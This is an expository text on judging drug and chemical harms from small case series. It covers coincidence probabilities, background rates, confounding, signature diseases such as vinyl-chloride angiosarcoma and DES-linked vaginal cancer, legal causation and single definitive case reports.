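Three reports are very unlikely to be coincidence if the illness is the rarest in the table, but they are no evidence against the drug if it is the most common. Bégaud and colleagues concluded that coincidence could explain at most one to three reports in most practical situations. For illnesses as rare as toxic epidermal necrolysis or agranulocytosis (a sudden loss of infection-fighting white blood cells), they considered more than three reports a strong warning that called for further investigation.

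Researchers have since used a minimum of three cases for much more common conditions. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, a study of reports to the FDA about a class of drugs used for Parkinson's disease, acknowledges that this is a problem. The background risk is about 0.00012% for toxic epidermal necrolysis but 5% for hypersexuality, one of the conditions in the study. Among 100,000 people on any drug, about 5,000 would have hypersexuality anyway. The four reports of it that the FDA received in 2004 were therefore weak evidence, whatever later studies found.

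The table assumes that doctors report every coincidence. This is cautious, because doctors fail to report coincidental cases as well as real ones. In *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide by drug-company safety staff, Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) suggest checking the result by multiplying the observed cases by up to ten, to allow for unreported ones. That can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose we expect 8.3 coincidental cases, doctors report a tenth of them, and three reports arrive. We should then compare the three reports with the 0.83 we would expect from coincidence, which gives a 5% chance of seeing three or more. Multiplying the reports by ten adds 27 guessed cases and compares 30 with 8.3, which lowers the chance to about one in 200 million.

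Hammad and colleagues also work through a real example without naming the drug. Nearly 30,000 patients had taken it, and a search found 18 reports of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), in which small clots form throughout the body. TTP is easy to confuse with a less dangerous blood disorder that the drug was already known to cause, and only five of the 18 cases met the diagnostic criteria. At a background rate of four per 100,000 people, one would expect about 1.1 cases, and the chance of five or more is 0.005. Counting all 18 would have made the drug look much worse, but the comparison would have been unfair because the background rate was based on confirmed cases.

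### Searching through thousands of pairs

One chance in 10 million is convincing if someone had a single drug and a single illness in mind, but monitoring centres look at many of each. Suppose a centre examines 62,000 pairs of a drug and an illness, where each drug is harmless and has 100,000 users, and each illness has a background rate of one in a million a year. In about 515 of those pairs, at least one user will develop the illness by coincidence within a month of the first tablet, and any doctor who sees such a case might write to a journal.

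Only about two of the 62,000 pairs will have two or more cases by coincidence. The expected number with three or more is 0.006, so the chance of finding even one such pair in the whole search is about 1 in 170. Three cases are therefore convincing even after a search through tens of thousands of pairs, but a single case is not.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the background rate, which is how often the illnesses occur without the drug. If they occur in one person in 100,000 a year, five or six harmless drugs will have three or more cases by chance. If they occur in one person in 10,000, more than 3,000 harmless drugs will have that many.

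Nobody has reliable figures for how many people take a drug, so analysts today usually check whether an illness makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a study of a group of multiple-sclerosis drugs, counted a signal only if four such methods agreed, two of which also required at least three cases. The researchers chose this strict rule partly because they were testing so many pairs of drugs and illnesses. They did not formally correct for the number of tests, reasoning that such screening only produces hypotheses.

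### The same result as odds

The chance that there would be three reports if the drug were harmless is one in 10 million. The chance that the drug is harmless, given three reports, is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 guide to trial design, says it is proper to combine prior opinion with statistical results in this way. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the drug causes the illness by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the drug causes the illness than if it doesn't.

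For Poisson counts the likelihood ratio is simple. If we expect *b* coincidental reports, and a harmful drug would add *a* more on average, then *n* reports give

likelihood ratio = (1 + *a*/*b*)^*n* × e^(−*a*)

Suppose a harmful drug would add three reports to the 0.0083 expected by coincidence. Each report then multiplies the odds by 361. The odds are also multiplied once by about 1/20, however many reports arrive, because a harmful drug should have produced some reports and the odds should fall if there are none. If the odds that this drug causes this illness start at 1 to 10,000, one report raises them to about 1 to 560, a second report raises them to roughly 2 to 3, and a third raises them to more than 230 to 1 in favour.

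With 8.3 expected coincidences, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.36. Three reports would leave the odds at an eighth of their starting value, because even a harmless drug should have produced more, and it would take ten reports to bring them back to where they began. (In practice a low count may just mean that few doctors reported.)

The starting odds are a guess. Someone who starts at one in a million reaches only about 2 to 1 after three reports of the very rare illness, and will want a fourth. Low starting odds also correct for many comparisons, because most of the drug-illness pairs a monitoring centre examines have no causal link.

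### How strong an effect must be

Coincidence is a minor problem when an illness is very rare, but missed harms are a larger one. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) modelled the chance that a monitoring system receives at least one report of a new reaction, and the chance that its staff can then rule out coincidence. Both chances were generally low. They inferred that when spontaneous reports reveal a new harm, the link between drug and illness must be strong.

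How much a drug must raise the risk of an illness before case reports reveal it depends on how many people take the drug and what share of cases doctors report. Suppose the illness has a background rate of one in a million a year, 100,000 people take the drug, and only cases within a month of taking it count. Suppose also that doctors report 15% of cases, which is typical for serious reactions. For an even chance of at least three reports, the drug would have to raise the number of cases to about 18, more than 2,000 times the background. A drug that multiplied the risk by 100 would most likely produce no reports.

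Case reports can cover only a small fraction of the cases that occur, as they did with the influenza vaccine Pandemrix. In *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014) looked at narcolepsy, a disorder of sudden sleep, among 688,566 vaccinated Finns aged 4 to 19. By mid-August 2010 the Finnish authorities had one report from this group, while an epidemiological study counted 46 cases. The paper shows that dividing the number of reports by the number of users still gives a lower limit for how often an illness follows a product, as long as each report describes a different, correctly diagnosed patient. In Finland that limit was one in 689,000, compared with about one in 15,000 in the epidemiological study.

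Some errors other than chance are also less likely to explain a strong effect. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, made this argument about treatments that work. In one of their examples, a child had a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. It had not moved in the previous two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues counted half a success for those two hours to avoid dividing by zero, and calculated that the bead was 1,440 times as likely to come out in ten seconds of treatment as in ten seconds without it.

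Parents and doctors are more likely to describe successes than failures, so this single case probably exaggerates the effect. But the method also worked in 15 of 19 children in a later series, and Glasziou and colleagues thought that was enough to recommend it without a randomised trial. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that an effect is very likely to be real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of a chance result is below 0.01. They admitted that any threshold is a matter of judgment.

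They chose 10 because of confounding, which occurs when users of a treatment differ from other people in some way that itself affects the outcome. Suppose that some factor multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*, and that a share *p*₁ of users and *p*₀ of non-users have it. A harmless drug will then appear to multiply the risk by

[1 + *p*₁(*R* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*R* − 1)]

If a factor multiplies the risk by 20 and is present in half the users but only 5% of non-users, a harmless drug will appear to multiply the risk by 5.4. To make the drug appear to multiply the risk by 10, a factor must multiply the risk by more than 10 and be more than ten times as common among users as among non-users. Doctors would often already know about such a factor. Later trials contradicted observational studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but those studies had found relative risks of only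 about 2 (or 0.5).

*When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, a later study with nearly the same title, examined 134 drugs and devices that American and European regulators had approved without randomised comparisons, and also arrived at a tenfold difference as a benchmark. That agreement is only modest support, because the study modelled regulators' decisions, and regulators can accept a large effect that is not real. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that in the extreme case, where an event can occur only in treated people, a control group cannot improve the evidence.

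Harms can easily pass the tenfold test. Three cases when 0.0083 were expected is a ratio of about 360. But the ratio is only as reliable as the expected number, which may be wrong because a drug's users are seldom a random sample of the population.

### What the arithmetic cannot exclude

The disease that the drug treats is the most troublesome confounder, because every user has it and most other people don't. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and multiplies the risk of some rare complication by 50, a harmless drug for it will appear to multiply the risk by about 48 compared with the general population, far above Glasziou's threshold. The background rate should therefore come from patients who have the same disease but don't take the drug, if anyone has measured it. Stricker and Psaty thought this kind of confounding was seldom a problem for rare adverse effects, because these unpredictable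 effects usually have nothing to do with the reason for treatment. That assumption is sensible for a skin reaction to a painkiller, but not for a complication that the treated disease can itself cause.

The background rate may also be wrong for other reasons. In aplastic anaemia, the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. INHN's *Incidences of AEs of Real World Interest and Limitations on Proof* cites rates from 0.7 to 4.1 cases per million people a year. Drugs, poisons and other outside causes account for an estimated 25–40% of cases, so the published rates already include some drug injuries and are slightly too high as a baseline for a harmless drug.

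Such errors matter most when the evidence is moderate. In the TTP example, doubling the background rate raises the chance of five or more coincidental cases from 0.5% to 7%. For the one-in-a-million illness, doubling the rate still leaves the chance of three cases at about one in 1.3 million. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the true rate among these patients is 100 times higher than published, perhaps because of the disease the drug treats. The odds after three reports then fall from over 230 to 1 in favour of causation to about 19 to 1 against. A calculated chance of one in 10 million is accurate only if we are almost that sure of the inputs.

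If a batch of a drug is contaminated with a poison, the calculation correctly rules out coincidence but doesn't show whether the drug or the impurity injured the patients. It also assumes that cases are independent, and cases caused by the same bad batch are not. Investigators can check whether the patients' tablets came from the same batch, and whether cases stop when that batch is gone. They should also be wary when all the cases come from one place. Hammad and colleagues warn that a cluster at one centre in a larger trial may reflect differences in training or a local bias in reporting.

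Finally, someone may have gathered the cases because they already suspected the drug. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* gives the example of natalizumab, a multiple-sclerosis drug known to carry a risk of a rare brain infection. So much has been written about that infection that doctors probably report it more readily when a patient is on natalizumab, a tendency epidemiologists call notoriety bias. Caster and colleagues excluded Pandemrix reports made after mid-August 2010 to avoid stimulated reporting.

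A suspicious investigator can also change the calculation without noticing. If we expect 0.0083 cases within a month of the first tablet, three are nearly impossible by chance. But if one of the three patients fell ill after eleven months, and the investigator stretches the window to a year to include that case, the expected number rises to 0.1 and the chance of three cases to about one in 6,500. Quoting the one-month probability for cases counted over a year would overstate the evidence more than a thousandfold. It is safer to use the first cases only to fix the diagnosis and the time window, and then to count the new ones.

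## Which diseases point to a single cause?

If three users of a new drug develop an illness that normally strikes one person in a million each year, coincidence is a poor explanation. But the three may have shared something besides the drug, such as another medicine or a place of work. A few diseases, which lawyers call signature diseases, also help rule out these other causes, because almost nothing except one exposure produces them.

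A signature disease is very rare in people without the exposure, and few other exposures cause it. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is rare enough, but many drugs can cause it, so if a patient has just started four of them, any of the four could be the cause. Chickenpox has only one cause, a virus, but before vaccination nearly every child caught it, so doctors would have seen it among children taking any medicine. Phocomelia came close to meeting both conditions, although an inherited mutation can produce similar defects.

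A rare disease can still have other strong causes, if few people are exposed to them. Thorium dioxide, which hospitals once injected to make blood vessels visible on X-rays, causes a rare liver cancer. So few people received it that it barely affects the national rate, but a doctor who finds three such cancers in one place has to ask whether the patients received it.

A signature disease requires only that nearly all the patients had the exposure, even if most exposed people stay well. The bacteriologist Robert Koch similarly at first wanted to find the suspected microbe in every patient with a disease and in nobody without it. *How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* recounts that he dropped the second requirement when he learned that healthy people can carry cholera bacteria.

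### Hill on specificity

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. The third was specificity, and his example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with less than one expected. Other cancers caused 11 deaths, about as expected, and all other diseases caused 67, compared with 72 expected.

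The normal figures for other diseases are part of the evidence, because if the refiners had just been poorer or less healthy than other men, they should have died more often of those diseases too. Hill thought nobody would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard, even though researchers had not identified the substance responsible.

Hill also warned against demanding specificity, the requirement that a cause be linked to only one disease. Contaminated milk spreads scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases, so a strict rule would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* reports that the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland later called the requirement "useless and misleading", because it assumes that a cause has only one effect, and smoking has many. The statisticians Cox and Wermuth thought it could apply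 where quite specific processes are at work. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* suggests that molecular research could make specificity useful again by tracing exactly how an agent produces a disease.

Rothman and Greenland rightly object that an exposure can have several effects, but this does little to weaken the evidence from signature diseases, which are diseases with very few causes. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, injures the bones of the fingers as well as the liver, but the liver cancer it causes is still just as distinctive.

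### Three men at one factory

Angiosarcoma is a cancer that grows from the lining of blood vessels. John Creech was the physician at a B.F. Goodrich factory near Louisville, Kentucky, that turned vinyl chloride into PVC, and Maurice Johnson was the company's medical director. They realised that three men with angiosarcoma of the liver had all worked in the same department, and reported the cases in *Angiosarcoma of liver in the manufacture of polyvinyl chloride* (Creech and Johnson, 1974). There was a fourth case by February 1974, when the US Centers for Disease Control published *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers*.

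The United States had only about 25 such cancers a year, or one for every eight million people. The department employed about 270 people. Even on the generous assumptions that 1,000 men passed through it and that their age and sex gave them ten times the national risk, we would expect only about 0.008 cases over seven years. The chance of three or more would be about one in 10 million, so such a cluster would be unlikely to arise by chance even in a search of tens of thousands of workplaces.

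The men could have shared some other hazard, so the arithmetic alone does not show that vinyl chloride was the cause. CDC noted that none of the men had a history of heavy drinking or of exposure to thorium dioxide or arsenic, the two substances already known to cause this cancer in people. All four had worked directly with the PVC process for at least 14 years before they fell ill.

Officials briefly disagreed about whether they knew that vinyl chloride was the cause. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the federal institute for workplace safety concluded that it was on February 1, a week after inspecting the plant. On February 9, CDC wrote only of a work-related carcinogen, "conceivably vinyl chloride itself". The caution was reasonable, because nobody yet had figures from other vinyl chloride plants. Experiments provided further evidence, since researchers had reported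 in 1971 that rats breathing very high concentrations of the gas developed tumours, though not in the liver. Falk and Carter write that most scientists accepted vinyl chloride as a carcinogen only after the three Louisville cases were announced.

The government then proposed cutting the permitted concentration from 500 parts per million to 1, and new cases among such workers virtually stopped.

A disease that points to a single cause doesn't help identify that cause if doctors miss the diagnosis. They had found only cirrhosis in two of the four men, and in one of them an autopsy revealed the cancer seven years later.

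### A cancer that was strange only in the young

Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to millions of pregnant women, hoping to prevent miscarriage. From 1966, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston saw clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina in teenagers and women in their early twenties. Doctors knew that older women got this cancer, but Herbst later recalled, in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, that "none of us had heard of it in young people".

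*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) compared eight patients with 32 young women without the cancer, four for each patient, born at the same hospital within five days of her. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. So in seven groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken the drug. If DES were harmless, the chance that she would be the patient's mother in all seven groups would be (1/5)⁷, or about one in 78,000.

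Better memory among the patients' mothers is a poor explanation for how many reported taking DES. Between two and four million American women took the drug, perhaps 3% of those who gave birth in the years it was used. If DES were harmless, we would expect about 0.24 users among eight mothers, even if they all remembered perfectly. The seven reported would be far too many even in a city where doctors prescribed it unusually often.

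A more serious rival explanation was that the cancer came from the problems DES was prescribed for. Women received DES because they were bleeding during pregnancy or had miscarried before, and Herbst's team found that both were somewhat more common among the patients' mothers. But women had bled and miscarried in every earlier generation, and their daughters had not developed this cancer in their teens. In 1971 the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy.

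Later studies of much larger groups confirmed the effect. Boekel, Verloop and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol*, followed 12,249 exposed Dutch women and found vaginal clear-cell cancer at 49 times the rate in the general population. The disease was still rare among exposed women. *Brain metastasis secondary to primary vaginal clear cell adenocarcinoma* puts their risk up to age 24 at no more than 1.4 per 1,000.

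The patients' ages made this cancer a much stronger clue. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) measured the background rate in women born before DES came into wide use. It was 0.28 per million a year at ages 40 to 44 and 1.86 at 65 to 69, so eight cases among women in their late sixties might have attracted no attention.

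### Parkinsonism within days

A common disease can also point to a single cause when it develops unusually fast. Parkinson's disease usually begins around age 60 and worsens over years. In 1982 the Californian neurologist William Langston examined a man in his early forties who had become almost unable to move or speak soon after injecting a drug sold as synthetic heroin. Doctors found other users in the same condition, and in 1983 Langston and his colleagues described four of them in the journal *Science*.

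Parkinsonism (the stiffness, slowness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease) has other causes, including antipsychotic drugs and some brain infections, but it is very rare in young adults. If one in 100,000 develops it each year and 1,000 people injected the new drug, we would expect 0.01 cases in a year. Hardly any cases become severe within days, so the expected number of cases like these was even smaller. As with the clots and low platelets that followed some adenovirus vaccines, the combination of features was much rarer than any single feature.

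The cases implicated the drug, but it was a mixture, so they did not show which compound was responsible. Its makers had intended to produce a painkiller called MPPP. When Langston's team analysed the material that two of the patients had used, they found mostly MPTP, a by-product of careless synthesis. A chemistry student in Maryland had developed the same condition in 1976 after making MPPP for himself. Chemists who investigated his case suspected MPTP, but rats given the compound did not develop lasting parkinsonism. The Californian cases revived the suspicion, and within a year researchers had used MPTP to reproduce the condition in monkeys. Researchers later found that the brain converts MPTP into a poison that accumulates in dopamine-producing cells, which also die in Parkinson's disease.

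### Looking back over decades

Langston could ask his patients what they had injected a few days earlier, but mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, usually appears decades after its cause. *Diffuse pleural mesothelioma and asbestos exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 patients in South Africa. Of these, 32 had probably been exposed to blue asbestos, most of them in the hills where it was mined.

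That proportion is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most residents of an asbestos district have probably breathed some asbestos. The stronger evidence was that doctors rarely saw the tumour elsewhere in South Africa. In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) then compared mesothelioma patients with patients who had other diseases. Among those with no known exposure at work or at home, 30.6% of the mesothelioma patients had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, against 7.6% of the other patients. The odds of having lived near a factory were therefore about five times as high among the mesothelioma patients. Across the whole study, the interval between first exposure and the final illness ranged from 16 to 55 years.

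### A new disease that took nine years to explain

Doctors did not suspect the right cause of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis until 2006, although a completely new disease should be the easiest to trace. Doctors in California had begun to see it in 1997, in patients with kidney failure whose skin had thickened and hardened, sometimes so badly that they could not bend their joints. Nobody could find convincing earlier cases, so the background rate was practically zero.

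Doctors had too many possible causes to consider. The patients had kidney failure, so they underwent dialysis, took many medicines and often had operations, but so did thousands of others who did not have the disease. Few doctors thought to ask about an MRI scan several weeks earlier. For some scans, hospitals inject a contrast agent containing the metal gadolinium. Healthy kidneys remove the agent within hours.

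The Austrian kidney specialist Thomas Grobner made the connection in January 2006. Nine of his dialysis patients had received gadolinium for a scan, and five had developed the disease within weeks. Later that year Danish doctors described 13 patients, all of whom had received the same gadolinium agent, gadodiamide. They could find no other exposure or event that more than a minority had in common. If one dialysis patient in five had such a scan in any given few months, the chance that 13 unconnected patients would all have had one is about one in 1.2 billion. (This assumes that the doctors did not find the patients through their scans.)

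Most dialysis patients who received gadolinium stayed well, and people with normal kidneys were hardly at risk. The risk came mainly from agents that hold the metal less tightly, so "gadolinium contrast" was too broad a description of the cause. After hospitals stopped giving those agents to patients with severe kidney failure, new cases almost disappeared.

### L-tryptophan, or something in it?

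In October 1989 doctors in New Mexico compared notes on three women with disabling muscle pain and extremely high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. All three had been taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a remedy for sleeplessness and low mood. State investigators quickly compared 11 patients with 22 other people. All 11 patients had taken L-tryptophan, but only two of the others had. Within weeks the FDA had most L-tryptophan withdrawn from sale. More than 1,500 Americans eventually fell ill, and over 30 died.

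The cases left little doubt that the tablets were responsible. But people had taken L-tryptophan for years without an epidemic, and it is a normal part of dietary protein, so something about the tablets had probably changed.

To find out what made some L-tryptophan users ill, investigators had to compare them with users who stayed well. In a Minnesota study, 29 of 30 patients had taken L-tryptophan made by one Japanese company, Showa Denko, but so had 21 of 35 users who stayed well. The odds of having used that company's product were about 19 times as high among the patients. Showa Denko had recently changed the bacteria it used to make L-tryptophan and cut back a purification step. Chemists found several impurities in the suspect batches, and one, known as EBT, was more common in the batches that patients had taken.

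That evidence makes a contaminant the more likely cause, but it never became as strong as the evidence against MPTP. Animal experiments with the impurities did not clearly reproduce the human disease, and some researchers reported harmful effects from pure L-tryptophan. A few patients also seem to have fallen ill before the manufacturing changes. People who had the tablets at home in 1989 did not need to know whether the contaminant or L-tryptophan itself was responsible, but a company that wanted to sell a purer version did. More cases from the same batches could not have settled this.

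### What a signature disease proves in court

An American plaintiff normally has to prove specific as well as general causation. If exposure multiplies the risk by *RR*, the share of exposed patients who would not have fallen ill without it is roughly

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused passes one half when the risk more than doubles, so many courts treat a doubling as a threshold. With a true signature disease, the share is 100%. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016) write in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* that general and specific causation then "collapse into a single inquiry".

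Gold and Green also contributed to Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), the current manual for American judges. Its epidemiology chapter defines a signature disease as one that occurs only with exposure to a particular agent, so the disease "necessarily implies the causal role of the agent". Its examples are asbestosis (scarring of the lungs by asbestos) and vaginal adenocarcinoma in young women exposed to DES before birth.

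Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) objects that the DES example is plainly wrong, because young women occasionally got this cancer without DES. The objection is correct, and the manual's definition is too absolute. But the mistake would rarely change the outcome for a woman who can prove her mother took the drug. With the Dutch figure of 49 times the usual rate, the formula gives a 98% probability that DES was responsible. Even the lower end of the study's margin of error, 21 times, gives 95%.

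Schachtman Law's objection about asbestosis is more damaging in practice. Only asbestos causes asbestosis, but on a scan it often looks the same as lung scarring with no known cause. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with scarred lungs have asbestosis, and doctors recognise 90% of these but wrongly diagnose it in 10% of the other 900. They will make 180 diagnoses of asbestosis, and half will be wrong. The manual's rule applies to people who have the disease, but a court knows only that someone was diagnosed with it.

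A signature disease also does not show which company made the drug. Many companies sold DES, and daughters often could not find out whose tablets their mothers had taken about 20 years earlier. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed them to sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its share.

### Fading signatures and circular ones

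Doctors find more causes of a disease as they study it. *Gynecologic Malignancies in Obstructed Hemivagina and Ipsilateral Renal Anomaly (OHVIRA) Syndrome*, a 2026 review, covers cancers in women born with a malformation of the genital tract. Some had clear-cell cancers, and when the original reports mentioned DES, they said the patient had not been exposed to it. For mesothelioma, Schachtman Law points to inherited mutations in a gene called BAP1. It also calls the idea that the disease is a signature of asbestos discredited, which goes too far for places with heavy exposure. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* describes 811 patients from a shipbuilding area, most of whom had worked in jobs such as shipbuilding. One had received radiotherapy, another possible cause, 34 years earlier, and there was too little information about the work of 79.

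A disease can also stop being a signature without any new discovery, because fewer people are exposed to the cause. Suppose that 3% of women were exposed to DES and that it multiplies the risk of clear-cell cancer by 49. For every 97 cases among unexposed women there will be 147 among exposed women, so about 60% of patients will have been exposed. Once doctors stop prescribing DES, that share falls to zero in later generations. Paul, Pal and Hayat (2025), in *Clear cell adenocarcinoma of the cervix, a rare entity of young females*, describe an 18-year-old Indian woman who had the cancer but no exposure to DES, though doctors in Boston in 1970 might well have suspected the drug in a patient like her.

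The argument is circular if doctors use the exposure to make the diagnosis and then use the diagnosis as evidence of the exposure. For example, if a doctor calls scarred lungs asbestosis because the patient worked in a shipyard, the diagnosis is no further evidence that the patient was exposed to asbestos there.

A similar problem arises when investigators assume there must have been an exposure and search until they find one. *Malignant mesothelioma following repeated exposures to cosmetic talc* describes 75 patients whose only known exposure to asbestos came from talcum powder, some brands of which contained it. Some people get mesothelioma without asbestos, and a great many people have used talc, so the lack of another known exposure doesn't prove that talc caused these cases. To show that it did, researchers would need to compare the patients' talc use with that of similar people without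 the disease, or examine the fibres in the patients' tissue.

The investigators of 1989 avoided this problem by leaving L-tryptophan out of the federal definition of the new syndrome. The definition required a high eosinophil count and disabling muscle pain, with no infection or tumour to explain them. Because doctors could report patients who had never taken L-tryptophan, the small number of such reports was evidence that the tablets caused the syndrome.

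## When can one patient prove that a drug did harm?

One patient is sometimes enough to prove that a drug did harm, although investigators needed several to connect vinyl chloride with angiosarcoma and DES with vaginal cancer. Aronson and Hauben argued in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006) that some case reports prove a drug harmed the patient, without a controlled study to confirm it. Aronson was a clinical pharmacologist at Oxford, and Hauben worked on drug safety at Pfizer.

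Unlike the report on Anna, a definitive report proves specific causation directly, and general causation follows from it.

### Four kinds of definitive report

Kidney stones are common, so a stone in someone who takes the HIV drug indinavir is weak evidence that the drug caused it. But if laboratory analysis shows that the stone consists of indinavir, it could not have formed without the drug, which rules out coincidence, earlier illness and other medicines as explanations. Aronson and Hauben list several other drugs that form stones, including the antiviral aciclovir and the antibiotic amoxicillin.

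Finding some of a drug in a patient's stone does not prove that the drug caused it. Triamterene, a drug that increases urine production, sometimes makes up nearly a whole stone and sometimes only a small part of one. A patient whose stone contains a small amount may have been forming stones anyway, and triamterene in the urine may have settled into one of them. Aronson and Hauben call the drug an innocent bystander in this case and do not count the report as definitive. Even when the stone is almost entirely triamterene, they conclude only that the drug caused it or made a major contribution. Drinking too little water, for example, may also have contributed.

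The place or pattern of an injury can also identify the drug. Some cancer drugs destroy tissue if they leak out of a vein, and the damage surrounds the spot where the needle went in. Aspirin held against the gum can leave an ulcer where the tablet lay. Any other cause would have to injure exactly the same spot. This evidence sometimes implicates the injection without identifying which part of it did the harm. In Nicolau's syndrome, skin dies after an injection into a muscle, and researchers do not know how much of the damage comes from the needle, the volume of fluid or the drug itself. A reaction around an injection may also be an allergy to latex in the cartridge, in which case Aronson and Hauben would blame the whole formulation rather than the drug.

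For some reactions, a doctor can reproduce the damage in a test. Suppose a patient gets a rash in sunlight while taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In photopatch testing, the doctor tapes two identical sets of patches to the patient's back. Each set includes patches containing the drug and patches containing only the substance used to dilute it. The doctor later shines ultraviolet light on the skin where one set was and keeps the other area dark. If the skin reacts only where it received both the drug and the light, neither an ordinary contact allergy nor general sensitivity to light explains the result.

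The test can miss a real allergy, and Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that mild irritation from the drug and from the light could together cause a false positive. A positive result also seems weaker evidence than a stone made of the drug, because the doctor tests fresh skin and not the original rash. Someone with a proven allergy to a drug in sunlight can still get sunburnt, so the original rash could have been sunburn.

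Finally, a product can infect the patient. Doctors treat some bladder cancers with BCG, a live bacterium better known as a tuberculosis vaccine, and it occasionally spreads through the body. Infections can come from many sources, so Aronson and Hauben require proof that the organism in the patient matches the one in the product or the contaminated batch.

### Without relying on timing

None of these four arguments depends on when the patient fell ill, whereas the usual methods of judging a case rely heavily on timing. The World Health Organization's category of "certain", as reproduced in *Natural and iatrogenic ocular manifestations of rheumatoid arthritis*, requires a plausible interval between taking the drug and falling ill, and a plausible response to stopping the drug. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire that *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* prints in full, gives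 two points if the illness came after the drug and two more if it returned when the drug was given again, but only one for objective evidence of the illness.

The first patient found with a stone made of a particular drug would score about five on that scale: two for the order of events, two for the absence of another cause and one for objective evidence. A "definite" reaction needs a score of at least nine, so this one would count only as "probable". The scale suits illnesses like Anna's hepatitis, where nobody can find the drug in the damaged tissue.

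Aronson and Hauben wanted to keep the older methods. A positive rechallenge, in which the symptoms return when the drug is restarted, provides separate evidence. It is more persuasive if the patient doesn't know that the drug has been restarted, because expectation then cannot produce the symptoms. Comparing the drug with a placebo strengthens the evidence further. Suppose a doctor gives the drug and a placebo in random order in each of five pairs of sessions, and symptoms follow only the drug every time. If the drug were harmless, the chance of that result would be at most 1 in 32.

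They also conceded that researchers would still need studies to measure the risk. A stone made of indinavir proves that the drug can form stones, but it does not show whether this happens to one user in ten or one in 100,000.

### Cancers after CAR-T therapy

In CAR-T therapy, a laboratory inserts a gene into some of a patient's T cells, a type of white blood cell, so that they attack the patient's cancer. A modified virus usually carries the gene into the cells' DNA, where the inserted gene can land in many places. If it lands near a gene that controls growth, the altered cell could become cancerous. In November 2023 the FDA warned of T-cell cancers arising in this way.

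*Peripheral T cell lymphoma following CD19-targeted chimeric antigen receptor T cell therapy* estimates 22 T-cell lymphomas among 34,400 treated patients, or 0.06%. Comparing groups of patients would be unlikely to reveal such a small risk. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 1,253 people in which about 5% developed a second cancer, whether they had received CAR-T or standard treatment. If half of them had CAR-T, we would expect only 0.4 T-cell lymphomas in that half.

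Doctors can test a single tumour for the inserted gene. If the tumour lacks the gene, it probably did not grow from an altered cell. *A clonally expanded nodal T-cell population diagnosed as T-cell lymphoma* reports that most second cancers after CAR-T do not appear to result from the insertion. One patient developed a T-cell lymphoma 54 days after treatment. Both this lymphoma and the patient's original cancer contained the Epstein-Barr virus, which can contribute to lymphoma. Even if a tumour lacks the inserted gene, the treatment could still have contributed to it, because CAR-T can also weaken the immune system, which may let other cancers grow.

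If the tumour does contain the gene, it grew from a cell the laboratory had altered. *At the Crossroads of Lineage* describes a patient with multiple myeloma who developed diarrhoea and lost weight four months after CAR-T. Doctors found a T-cell lymphoma in the small intestine. The tumour cells were using the inserted gene, which was at a single site, inside a gene called SSU72. Tests for Epstein-Barr virus were negative.

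That proves where the cancer came from, but not that the insertion made the cell cancerous. *Current landscape of vector safety and genotoxicity* describes another patient, who developed a T-cell lymphoma one month after CAR-T. The tumour made large amounts of the inserted gene's product. But about nine months earlier, before the laboratory altered any T cells, the patient's blood-forming cells already had damaging mutations in TET2 and DNMT3A, two genes often faulty in blood cancers. The inserted gene had landed in three places, none of them in a gene usually associated with leukaemia. A cell that was already becoming cancerous may have acquired the gene in the laboratory, much as a growing kidney stone can acquire triamterene.

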